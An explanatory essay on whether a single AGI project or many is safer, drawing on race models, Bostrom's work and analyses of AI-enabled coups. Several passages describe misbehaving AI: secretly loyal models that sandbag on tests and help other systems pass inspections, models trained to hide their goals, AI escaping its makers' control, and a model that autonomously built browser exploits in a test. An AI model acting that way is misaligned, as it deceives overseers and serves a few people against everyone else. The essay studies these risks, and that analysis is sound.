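# Whether one dominant AGI project is safer than many, and how to stop a single actor from misusing advanced AI

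## What the question asks and how things stand

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it, and they talk openly of going on to build superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Whoever controlled such a system would have great power over everyone else, so it matters how many controllers there are. Some people want a single project, in which one company, state or coalition alone develops the most capable AI. They fear that if many groups have such AI, one of them will eventually be reckless or malicious. Others are more afraid of a single project, because there might be nobody left who could check its power.

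In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put a version of this choice to the company's staff. He described three paths to safe superintelligence that people in the industry have discussed, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported on 19 October. OpenAI did not publish the talk. The Chinese business outlet 虎嗅网 says in *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026) that the report relies on two people who knew what happened at the meeting.

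Altman favours an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Companies would keep building their own models, and the inspectorate would enforce safety standards on all of them. Altman had already written in 2023, with OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, that such a body might need powers to inspect systems, demand audits and track the use of computing power and energy.

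A merger of the leading laboratories is the alternative that Altman called the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Years ago Hassabis suggested an AI counterpart to CERN, the physics laboratory that many European states fund together. In Altman's version the main laboratories would merge, or pass their work through one body that supplies new models to the participating countries. (Hassabis's own recent proposal, from July 2026, is a good deal milder: a standards body that tests models before release.)

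In the remaining path, one firm disables all its rivals. A developer builds AI that can improve itself, becomes rich and powerful as a result, and then uses that power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. Altman named this the "Eliezer plan" after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had once used burning all GPUs as an example of how drastic an act it would take to stop other developers, while saying that he was not proposing it. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes Altman rejecting the plan: "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He included it only for completeness, according to 龙 in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, although some employees heard a dig at Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, because some of its leading figures have ties to Yudkowsky.

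Altman also told staff that OpenAI must decide within a year which path to push for, and that it must not lose ground to competitors until then. The two statements are in tension. An inspectorate and a merger both require large-scale agreement among companies or governments. If they fail to agree and everyone keeps racing, the race may still produce a winner, and the outcome Altman calls terrible could come about without anyone choosing it.

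In a related proposal made public on 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for laboratories to agree on shared limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and for developers to have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the proposal does not settle who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. An inspectorate would exist to check compliance and respond to violations.

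### Misuse by outsiders and misuse by insiders

People on every side of this debate say they want to prevent "misuse", but the word covers two different dangers. The first is that an outsider, such as a criminal gang, a terrorist group or a hostile state, steals, downloads or rents a dangerous system. The second is that whoever legitimately holds the system misuses it. That might be a chief executive, a few engineers with the right passwords, or a government that has taken charge of the company.

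A small experiment illustrates the outsider problem. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, tested a Chinese model called GLM 5.3 on the Firefox web browser. The model studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but that had not yet reached users, worked out which flaws they repaired, and built web pages that exploited those flaws. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it broke into six recent versions for about $1,000 each, without human input. Epoch ran the experiment offline, but a criminal could do the same online because GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model. This means that anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it with enough computing power.

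The natural way to slow proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, is secrecy. A developer can keep its models' weights on guarded servers and bar anyone outside the company from using the most dangerous models.

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers a company that keeps its most advanced AI internal and sells it to nobody, including the government. Cotra argues that with a vast superintelligent workforce to itself, the company could plausibly develop weapons that threaten the US military. The secrecy that keeps the AI from criminals also shuts out the customers, auditors and rivals who might have noticed what the company was doing or had the means to resist it.

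Cotra proposes requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. This would end insiders' monopoly on the strongest models, but it would also make those models available to some buyers who mean harm. Reducing one danger can therefore increase the other, and much of the disagreement over single and multiple projects depends on which danger a person thinks is worse.

Some measures avoid the conflict. Cotra also worries about a company whose AI runs police forces and armies while secretly serving the chief executive, which would be like having a government staffed by foreign double agents. A hidden disposition to serve one person or group, trained into a model, is called a secret loyalty. To prevent this, Cotra proposes that developers train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and set up internal controls that make secret retraining hard. Neither step gives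 outsiders anything, but both need a third party to verify that the company has complied, and if that party is the state, it needs watching too. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader named Linch wrote that partial or full nationalisation seems much more likely than a company overpowering the government. The executive branch would then have a large say in what the models are trained to value and who gets to use them.

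The weight to give the outsider danger depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easily attackers can cause harm compared with how easily defenders can prevent or limit it when both have the same technology. In the Firefox case, the same model could in principle help the browser's developers find flaws and release fixes sooner. Societies can live with proliferation as a nuisance if defenders usually win such contests, but if attackers usually win, a single leak could be a catastrophe and drastic restrictions start to look reasonable.

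A thief with a copy of the weights still needs compute, the computing power (mainly specialised chips) used to train and run models. Running thousands of copies at once or training a successor takes a great many chips. Chips are physical objects in known buildings, which makes them easier to watch than files. They are also unevenly spread, with 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

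### The field in December 2026

No single AGI project dominates today. A frontier developer is an organisation whose models are among the most capable in existence. Three American companies clearly qualify: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their models are close in capability, and the ranking changes from month to month.

In October 2026 the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three points of one another on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave 169 to both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 166 to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The gap is small but probably real, because under Epoch's revised statistics GPT-6 Astra had a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which also scored 166. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable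 5.2, which scored 174. By 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked second, behind Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

It isn't even clear who leads. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported on 26 November that GPT-6.2 Astra came top on a different set of 206 tasks, drawn from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. All these rankings compare released models, so a laboratory holding back a much stronger one could be further ahead than any public table shows.

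Other American companies, including Meta, and a group of Chinese developers that publish their weights are behind the leaders. One of the Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, judged it competitive with the top American models, according to *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026). The best open-weight models are still some months behind the closed ones, and Epoch's October estimate put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Unless something changes, a capability that only Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has today will therefore probably be available before long to anyone with enough chips.

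The US government has so far preferred voluntary agreements with these companies. At the end of September 2026, President Trump announced a voluntary safety accord after meeting with executives including Elon Musk of SpaceX, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's choice to cooperate with the industry instead of regulating it. At the same event, Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", so in US government usage the phrase can now mean any AI, including systems that fall far short of superintelligence in the technical sense.

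Today's models fall short of it. They also fall short of AGI, at least judging by ordinary office work. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch gave six models, including those two, tasks from its employees' jobs, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. In an earlier round, in October, the models were strongest on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and weakest at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

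### How a lead of months could become dominance

That last weakness matters because designing experiments and interpreting results is what AI researchers do. If AI learns to do it well, one project could quickly pull well ahead in what is now a close race. Cotra argues that during an intelligence explosion, when AI does AI research and so speeds up its own improvement, the same gap in calendar time becomes a much larger gap in capability.

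A hypothetical example shows how a small lead can grow. Suppose two laboratories are three months apart, each making one month of progress per month, and research becomes ten times faster for any laboratory whose models reach a certain level. In the three months between the leader and the follower reaching that level, the leader makes progress that would have taken thirty months at the old pace. The follower is still only three months behind by the calendar, but the gap in capability is ten times larger. If each improvement in AI makes research faster again, the gap keeps growing even after the follower speeds up.

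The argument has weak points. Research needs experiments, which need chips, so a laboratory waiting for chips gains less from cleverer researchers. If the leader sells its best model, rivals can buy it and use it in their own research. Ideas leak when staff change jobs, and model weights can leak too. Cotra also treats the outcome as uncertain, giving it "a good chance" that depends heavily on how fast AI moves from matching human researchers to far surpassing them.

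A company with a large lead in AI capability would still have to turn that lead into power over others, and Cotra sees two ways it could. It could sell its AI to police forces and armies, which would come to depend on it because nothing weaker could protect them from AI that strong. People might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". Or it could sell nothing and build weapons. Either way, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including governments.

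Outsiders can't easily tell whether the process has begun. The evaluation group METR finds that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Fable 5.2 scored higher than Epoch's trend line predicted, which would fit an acceleration, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point. Because these abilities are hard to measure, a government that planned to step in once one company pulled away might learn of it only after the gap had opened.

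Cotra mentions one more option, keeping several companies level with one another, but doubts it. Companies in a tight race have less time to make their systems safe, and nobody knows how to engineer a tie. Other people think a tie is worth having, and theirs is one of five main positions. The first is that a single organisation should be far enough ahead to take its time over safety and to stop reckless rivals. The second, held by those who favour a tie, is that several projects should compete so that none can dominate. The third is an international project shared by many states, which is close to Altman's merger and would keep a single developer but divide control of it. The fourth is a treaty that would leave the rivals separate but hold them to common limits, backed by an inspectorate like the one Altman favours and perhaps by the threat of retaliation. The fifth, which is not on Altman's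 list, is to let capable AI spread widely and put effort into stronger defences. Supporters of these positions disagree on four questions: whether defence can keep up with attack, whether developers can keep dangerous models from bad actors, whether control of chips can stop a rogue project, and whether developers and governments can restrain one another. Someone confident about defence has little reason to fear wide access. Someone who doubts defence but trusts governments to control chips and watch each other will probably lean towards a treaty. Someone who also doubts mutual restraint may end up backing a single project despite strongly disliking it.

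## The case for one project

The argument for a single project starts with arithmetic. Suppose every AGI project has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in any given year, whether through an accident, a theft or a deliberate attack, and suppose one project's luck has no bearing on another's. A project gets through a year safely with probability 1 − p. For n projects to get through t years, every one of them must be safe in every year, and the probability of that is (1 − p) multiplied by itself nt times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

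1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

If p is 1% and t is ten years, one project has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, three together have a 26% chance, and thirty have a 95% chance. Nobody knows the real value of p, and 1% is only an illustration, but the pattern holds for any small value. For thirty projects to be as safe as one, each would have to be about thirty times safer than that one project, with a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 3,000.

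Projects and years count equally in the formula, so one project that runs for thirty years has the same 26% risk as three that run for ten. Having one project therefore mainly gives the developer more time, which it has to use to lower p. Supporters think it would, because with no close competitor it could test each model thoroughly, use it for safety research, and wait for the results before training the next.

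### Are the risks really independent and equal?

Failures at different projects are probably correlated. Frontier developers use similar training methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they may all share a flaw. If there were a 10% chance that the method everybody uses produces AI that turns on its makers, and no other risk, the chance of catastrophe would be 10% whether there were one project or thirty. In reality, some risks are presumably specific to one project, such as a rogue employee, while others could affect every project, such as a basic misunderstanding of how to train AI safely.

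Projects also affect one another's risk. A developer with a rival close behind may skip tests, in which case p rises along with n. But more laboratories also make it more likely that one will find a cheap way to make AI safe, or clear evidence that a common method is dangerous, and either discovery could lower p for everyone.

It is also unrealistic to assume that every project carries equal risk. Suppose two careful projects each have a 0.1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, and a reckless one has a 5% risk. Over ten years, the chance that at least one of the three causes a catastrophe is 41%. Closing one of the careful projects barely changes that, but closing the reckless one cuts it to 2%. If only the reckless project remains, the chance is 40%. The risk depends much more on which projects remain than on how many. A race is a poor way to choose the remaining project because it favours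 whoever spends the least time on safety.

The number of projects may also be the wrong thing to count, because the danger comes from particular decisions, such as training a new model or giving it more freedom to act. A merged project with three laboratories' chips might make as many of those decisions as the three did separately, and make them sooner. The formula also leaves out defence, since other people with capable AI might contain a failure before it became a catastrophe.

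So the percentages are much less reliable than they look. But the worry still applies to failures that are specific to one project and that nobody else can contain. Each extra project adds some risk of such a failure, and a careless one adds a lot.

### When well-meaning developers disagree

Even if every developer were careful and public-spirited, having more of them would make one kind of mistake more likely. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people can each do something that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each will do it only if it seems likely to do more good than harm. If the action is in fact harmful, most of them will hold back, but it will still happen if just one of them badly overrates it and goes ahead.

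In their model, each person's estimate is the action's true value plus a random error. If each person has a chance q of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − q)^N, the same form as the formula for repeated catastrophes. Suppose an action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

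One historical example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. Many others could have imported rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse may be worse among AI companies than in the model, where people are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. Someone who thinks AGI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to found a company to build it. Bostrom and colleagues raise a general version of this worry about holding a vote among everyone able to act. People who had judged the action a bad idea might never have acquired the means to take it, so they would have no vote.

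Their remedies don't all require a single developer. People can pool their information, or each can demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, that person should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above 0, but if four people can, each should wait for an estimate above 1. A group can also let one member decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the group's bias towards action. A majority vote does better, because individual errors tend to cancel out.

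The curse is therefore a reason to make one joint decision, which separate companies could do by voting. It would be hard to get the outvoted companies to respect the result, and a single project avoids this problem because it has no rivals to outvote. Group decisions also have the opposite problem, that one overly pessimistic member can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the UN Security Council as an example, and an AI treaty that needed every country's signature would have the same problem.

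Bostrom and colleagues also consider an objection from history, that a good deal of progress came from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the US government's secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends such people. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that some rashness helped. Neither reply establishes how often defiance does good. But a leak is a poor comparison for releasing an AI that could kill millions, since no later success would make up for those deaths.

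### How bad could one failure be?

The case so far depends on a single failure being disastrous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers whether some future technology could make it so. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

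Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Threats of punishment would deter most people, but some would use the bomb whatever the consequences for themselves, and a few hundred such people could destroy a few hundred cities. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, a fact Bostrom attributes to luck.

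The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in basic ways. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Three features of the world would have to change: weak policing, which can't reliably stop small groups; weak global governance, which can't reliably make states cooperate; and the wide range of human motives, since a few people want destruction.

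Bostrom also describes black balls that don't require terrorists, including weapons that reward whichever state strikes first, small harms that add up when millions of people commit them, and experiments with a hidden flaw. One of his imaginary cases closely resembles the race for AGI. Suppose the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had calculated a 1% chance that their test would ignite the atmosphere and end all life, and had needed ten more years to find out whether it would. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler wouldn't wait.

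Bostrom considers four remedies. He sees limited promise in restricting technology, because stopping all invention is unrealistic, though avoiding a few especially dangerous lines of research makes sense. Changing people's motives would have to work on almost everyone. That leaves much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance. To show how far the policing might have to go, he imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI checks the recordings for signs of an attack. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. The governance could come from an international institution, but Bostrom notes that in theory it could also come from one superpower dominant enough to impose order on everyone else in an emergency.

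A single AGI project with a decisive strategic advantage could be that superpower, so the hypothesis supports the case for one project, though with heavy qualifications. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that mass surveillance could protect despots, and that if the wrong people captured a world government, political progress might end permanently. He does not say whether the protection is worth those dangers. A company that was merely the only one building AGI would not provide the policing or the governance unless it used its AI to control what everyone else did.

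### A model of the race

The imaginary physicists took a risk they disliked because a rival might get there first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that pressure mathematically. In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

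A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The question is what safety level the teams will settle on, given that each is responding to the others. That point is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

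- its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and taking the win from a rival is worth se, so it gains εse/μ;
- it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/n.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en), capped at 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ is at least en. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

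The result changes when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, because they have no other way to win. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader watches whoever is in second place, and its safety level equals the size of its lead divided by e. A leader with a narrow lead takes hardly any precautions. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2:

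| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Today's frontier developers, with their public test scores and narrow leads, are closest to the bottom row.

In the model, adding teams nearly always raises the chance of disaster. The exception is that extra teams can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

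Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. But their model can't show that a lone project would be safe, because it assumes that a team without rivals gains nothing by cutting corners and so chooses complete safety. A real lone developer could be overconfident or badly run, or could misuse its AI on purpose. The model also treats safety purely as a competitive disadvantage, whereas some of it helps a company compete, since customers don't want AI they can't trust. The model does explain how sensible people who all want to avoid a disaster can end up making one likely.

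### A national Manhattan Project

Merging the American laboratories would end the race between them, but not the race with China. The best-known official proposal for a big national effort was meant to win that race. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners approved.

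The commissioners asked for something looser than the single secret laboratory the comparison suggests. Congress would authorize and fund multi-year contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders. Neither measure would merge the companies or set safety conditions. There could be just as many developers as before, with more money and more reason to hurry.

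Political conditions favored the proposal. Axios (2025) reported that both parties broadly wanted to outcompete China, while neither the Trump administration nor Congress planned to regulate AI much. The government has since set up something far smaller than a Manhattan Project. In October 2026, President Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

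A government that took over AGI development would need a more careful plan than the commissioners'. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) outlines what one might look like, without taking a position on whether centralising is a good idea. The government might not have to nationalise anything. It could perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, to claim so much of the country's compute that nobody else could train a frontier model, although lawyers disagree about how far the act reaches.

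In this design, engineers would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a predefined list. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, the system American intelligence agencies use to alert the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and a board of technical experts empowered by Congress could forbid a new training run. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

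Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to keep the option of slowing down if the evidence shows that AGI can't be built both quickly and safely. The case for one project depends on this, because a lead is worth having only if the leader is willing to use the extra time for safety. Slowing down would be very hard for a programme that Congress had funded to beat China. The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Many of its scientists had justified their work by the danger of a Nazi bomb, yet they carried on after Germany's defeat, as Bostrom recounts in his paper on the vulnerable world. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years. Soviet spies helped to end it, but without them the Soviet Union would still have had a bomb within another year or two.

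In *The Manhattan Trap*, published around the start of 2025, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a national race to superintelligence is self-defeating. They start from the assumptions that make racing attractive, namely that superintelligence would give its first holder a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a government that sees itself losing has strong reasons to sabotage or attack the leader, so the race could start a war. An AI powerful enough to defeat a rival's armed forces might also be powerful enough to escape its makers' control, and the race would have left them little time to make it safe. Even if they kept control, a few people in the winning government would hold power that democratic institutions might be unable to check.

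Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it expects the other to race. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, reliable ways for each country to check on the other could be enough to stop the race.

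Whether they are right depends on how leaders rate their chances. A president who thought that America would almost certainly win, and that the AI would almost certainly obey, might prefer victory to mutual restraint, and better inspections wouldn't change that preference. But the argument seriously weakens the case for a single national project. In the race model, for example, when nobody knows any team's capability, the chance of disaster depends only on enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). Going from four companies with an enmity of 0.5 to two national projects with an enmity of 1 therefore doesn't change the danger.

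### Stopping everyone else

To remain the only project, the leader has to do something about its rivals. If they are only months behind, a careful leader that pauses for a year of safety tests could see several less careful developers catch up. In the most extreme version of the single-project approach, which Altman called the "Eliezer plan", the first project to build AGI therefore uses it to prevent anyone else from building one.

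In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that while only one or a few groups had AGI, one of them would have to perform a "pivotal act", a very large action that stopped everyone else from building an AI that destroyed the world. Making one weak system safe would achieve little if a competitor could build a deadly one six months or three years later. His example, which he did not endorse, was burning all GPUs. He thought a real pivotal act would take slightly less power than that. He also considered the example a bad choice technically, because machines that hunted down every GPU on Earth would have to operate in such a complicated environment that making them safe would be needlessly hard.

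The plan also has a political problem. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that if a laboratory intends to shut down all the others by force, they have good reason to distrust it, and cooperation becomes harder long before it has the power to act. In the race model, this intention raises e. To a nuclear-armed government, a foreign company or state preparing to disable its data centres would look like an enemy preparing for war. The holder would have to succeed everywhere at once, using an AI it had built in a hurry, and the rest of the world would then have to trust the holder with unchecked power.

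In recent years, Yudkowsky has campaigned for something very different. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big computing clusters, track every GPU sold, and be willing to use airstrikes to destroy a data centre that broke the agreement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an international treaty under which nobody could own more than about eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without monitoring. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If p is that close to 1, a single project is about as deadly as thirty, and the only safe option is to have none.

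## The case against one project

Yudkowsky fears that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. If developers solve that problem and their AI reliably does what its owners want, the danger comes from the owners. A single project would give a few people control of the world's most capable AI, and everyone else would have to resist them with something weaker.

Critics of a single project think the few people in charge of it would be the most likely to seriously misuse advanced AI. A terrorist group would have to obtain a powerful model, find the chips to run it, and beat defenders who might have better AI. The head of the only AGI project would already have the model and chips, a legitimate reason to use them, and no equally equipped opponent. A ruler with the only superintelligence might also never lose power, whereas survivors of most attacks can rebuild and take precautions.

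In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) think the head of the project would most plausibly want only a moderate amount of power at first. That person might later take more because they believe that holding back would lead to a global catastrophe. People who set up a single project to save the world from reckless rivals already hold a milder version of that belief.

More projects mean more chances for one to go wrong, which is an argument for having few. The same reasoning applies to the successive leaders of a single project. A project that lasts for decades will have several, and it takes only one of them to seize power permanently. If each of six leaders had a 5% chance of using the project to do so, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

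### How AI could remove the obstacles to a coup

Nobody can seize a country alone today. A coup needs soldiers who will follow the plotters' orders, or at least not stop them, and a new ruler needs officials and workers to keep doing their jobs. Any of these people can refuse. Davidson and colleagues point out that mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI could do all of these people's jobs, their refusal would matter much less.

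Even without a plot to seize power, an army might replace soldiers with AI that openly obeys one person. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which is a respectable reason to want military AI to follow their orders, and in a war there might be little time to argue. Armies now design their AI to follow instructions and rely on human operators to keep its use legal. If an army removed those operators without changing the AI's design, it would no longer be anyone's job to refuse illegal orders.

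Secret loyalties are a less visible route to misuse. A chief executive could replace the company's researchers with AI that obeys the chief executive, then order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to them too. Each generation would build the next and pass on the loyalty, until one was designing systems for the army. The army would inspect the systems it bought, but the models designing them could by then be working hard to make them pass.

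Researchers have already trained models that hide their goals. Davidson and colleagues judged in April 2025 that this deception was basic and easy to discover, and that building it into a prominent model would take too much technical work to go unnoticed. They expect both obstacles to weaken as AI takes over AI research. Detection methods will improve too, so secret loyalties may never become harder to detect than to create. But an auditor would still be at a disadvantage if the developer had much better AI.

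A few people could also gain exclusive access to the most capable models. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough chips to run between a million and ten billion copies of an AI as efficient as a human brain, all working day and night. They divide the company's forecast computing capacity, about 10²³ operations per second, by estimates for the brain, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), which is less than a seventh of even the low estimate. Any of those people could have quit or talked, and a few did pass secrets to the Soviet Union.

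Exclusive access could begin as a sensible precaution. A project might bar most of its staff from a model that can design weapons, while its leaders keep access, saying they need it for their work. If the model were secretly loyal to the leaders, they could tell it to do badly on tests, and outsiders would underestimate its abilities.

A single project makes it easier to use advanced AI to stage a coup. With several developers of similar ability, a government can use one company's models to monitor another's. With only one supplier, a hidden loyalty or a security flaw could affect every AI system the government runs, and nobody outside the project would know enough to find it. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments to avoid centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They don't estimate how many leaders would attempt a coup, and they think the risk is serious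 even with several companies. Their argument also assumes AI far more capable than the models of 2025, and much of it assumes that armies and governments rely heavily on that AI.

Cotra argues that one company could overpower states, and explains why states might come to rely on that company. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people will need AI to protect themselves from AI. Auditors may need it to spot fraud that is too fast and subtle for people, and police may need it to stop murders by drone. Each purchase makes sense by itself, but if one company pulled far ahead, these purchases could together leave a country dependent on it.

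Cotra concludes that "private companies should not have the power of nation states". A government would have many chances to step in before a company gained that power, since it controls the courts and the police and can cut off a data centre's electricity. But if the government took over the company, it would have both the company's AI and an army.

### Would such power be wrong even in good hands?

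Some people object to a dominant project even if its leaders would never abuse their position. Companies and campaigners gain influence legitimately when they sell people things they want or persuade them, because people can refuse. A project strong enough to take over the world has removed that option for every other country, organisation and person without asking them. They may be happy with what it does next, but they live as they do only because it allows them to. The philosopher Philip Pettit similarly argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time.

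People behave decently partly because they depend on others who are about as powerful as they are. If one project became so powerful that its leader needed nobody's help, votes or money, the leader would be free of that pressure. The project would also attract people who want to control it.

Most people would probably accept rescue by an illegitimate project if the alternative were human extinction. The legitimacy objection is therefore a reason to look hard for other options, but it can't rule out a single project by itself. It is also hard to say at what point a company does something wrong if it becomes dominant through ordinary, fair sales. A large international coalition would have a better claim to rule than a company if citizens had agreed to it, but there might be no time to ask them once an intelligence explosion had begun.

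Altman's objections are mostly about the distribution of power. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and he promised that OpenAI would resist the first outcome. The podcast Cheeky Pint (2026) published an October interview with him as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. In it, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, he said he would prefer "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one immensely intelligent AI. He argued that society is robust because many people work together and keep one another in check, and he hopes that many AIs could do the same.

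Who controls the AIs matters more than how many there are. A trillion copies of one company's model could all share one secret loyalty, and the company could switch them all off on the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI hopes to sell AI to nearly everyone, so Altman's principles suit its business, but that doesn't make them wrong.

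Altman also worries that fear of AI could lead people to hand power to a few. In August 2026 he described people so nervous about losing control of AI that they feel a need to protect the world, and are ready to give up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took this as a swipe at Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A well-meaning single project might come about in the way Altman described.

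### Racing, power and security

A single project would have effects besides concentrating power, and some might be good. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tried to weigh these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research group Forethought. They compare one Western project with several and assume that China keeps developing AI either way.

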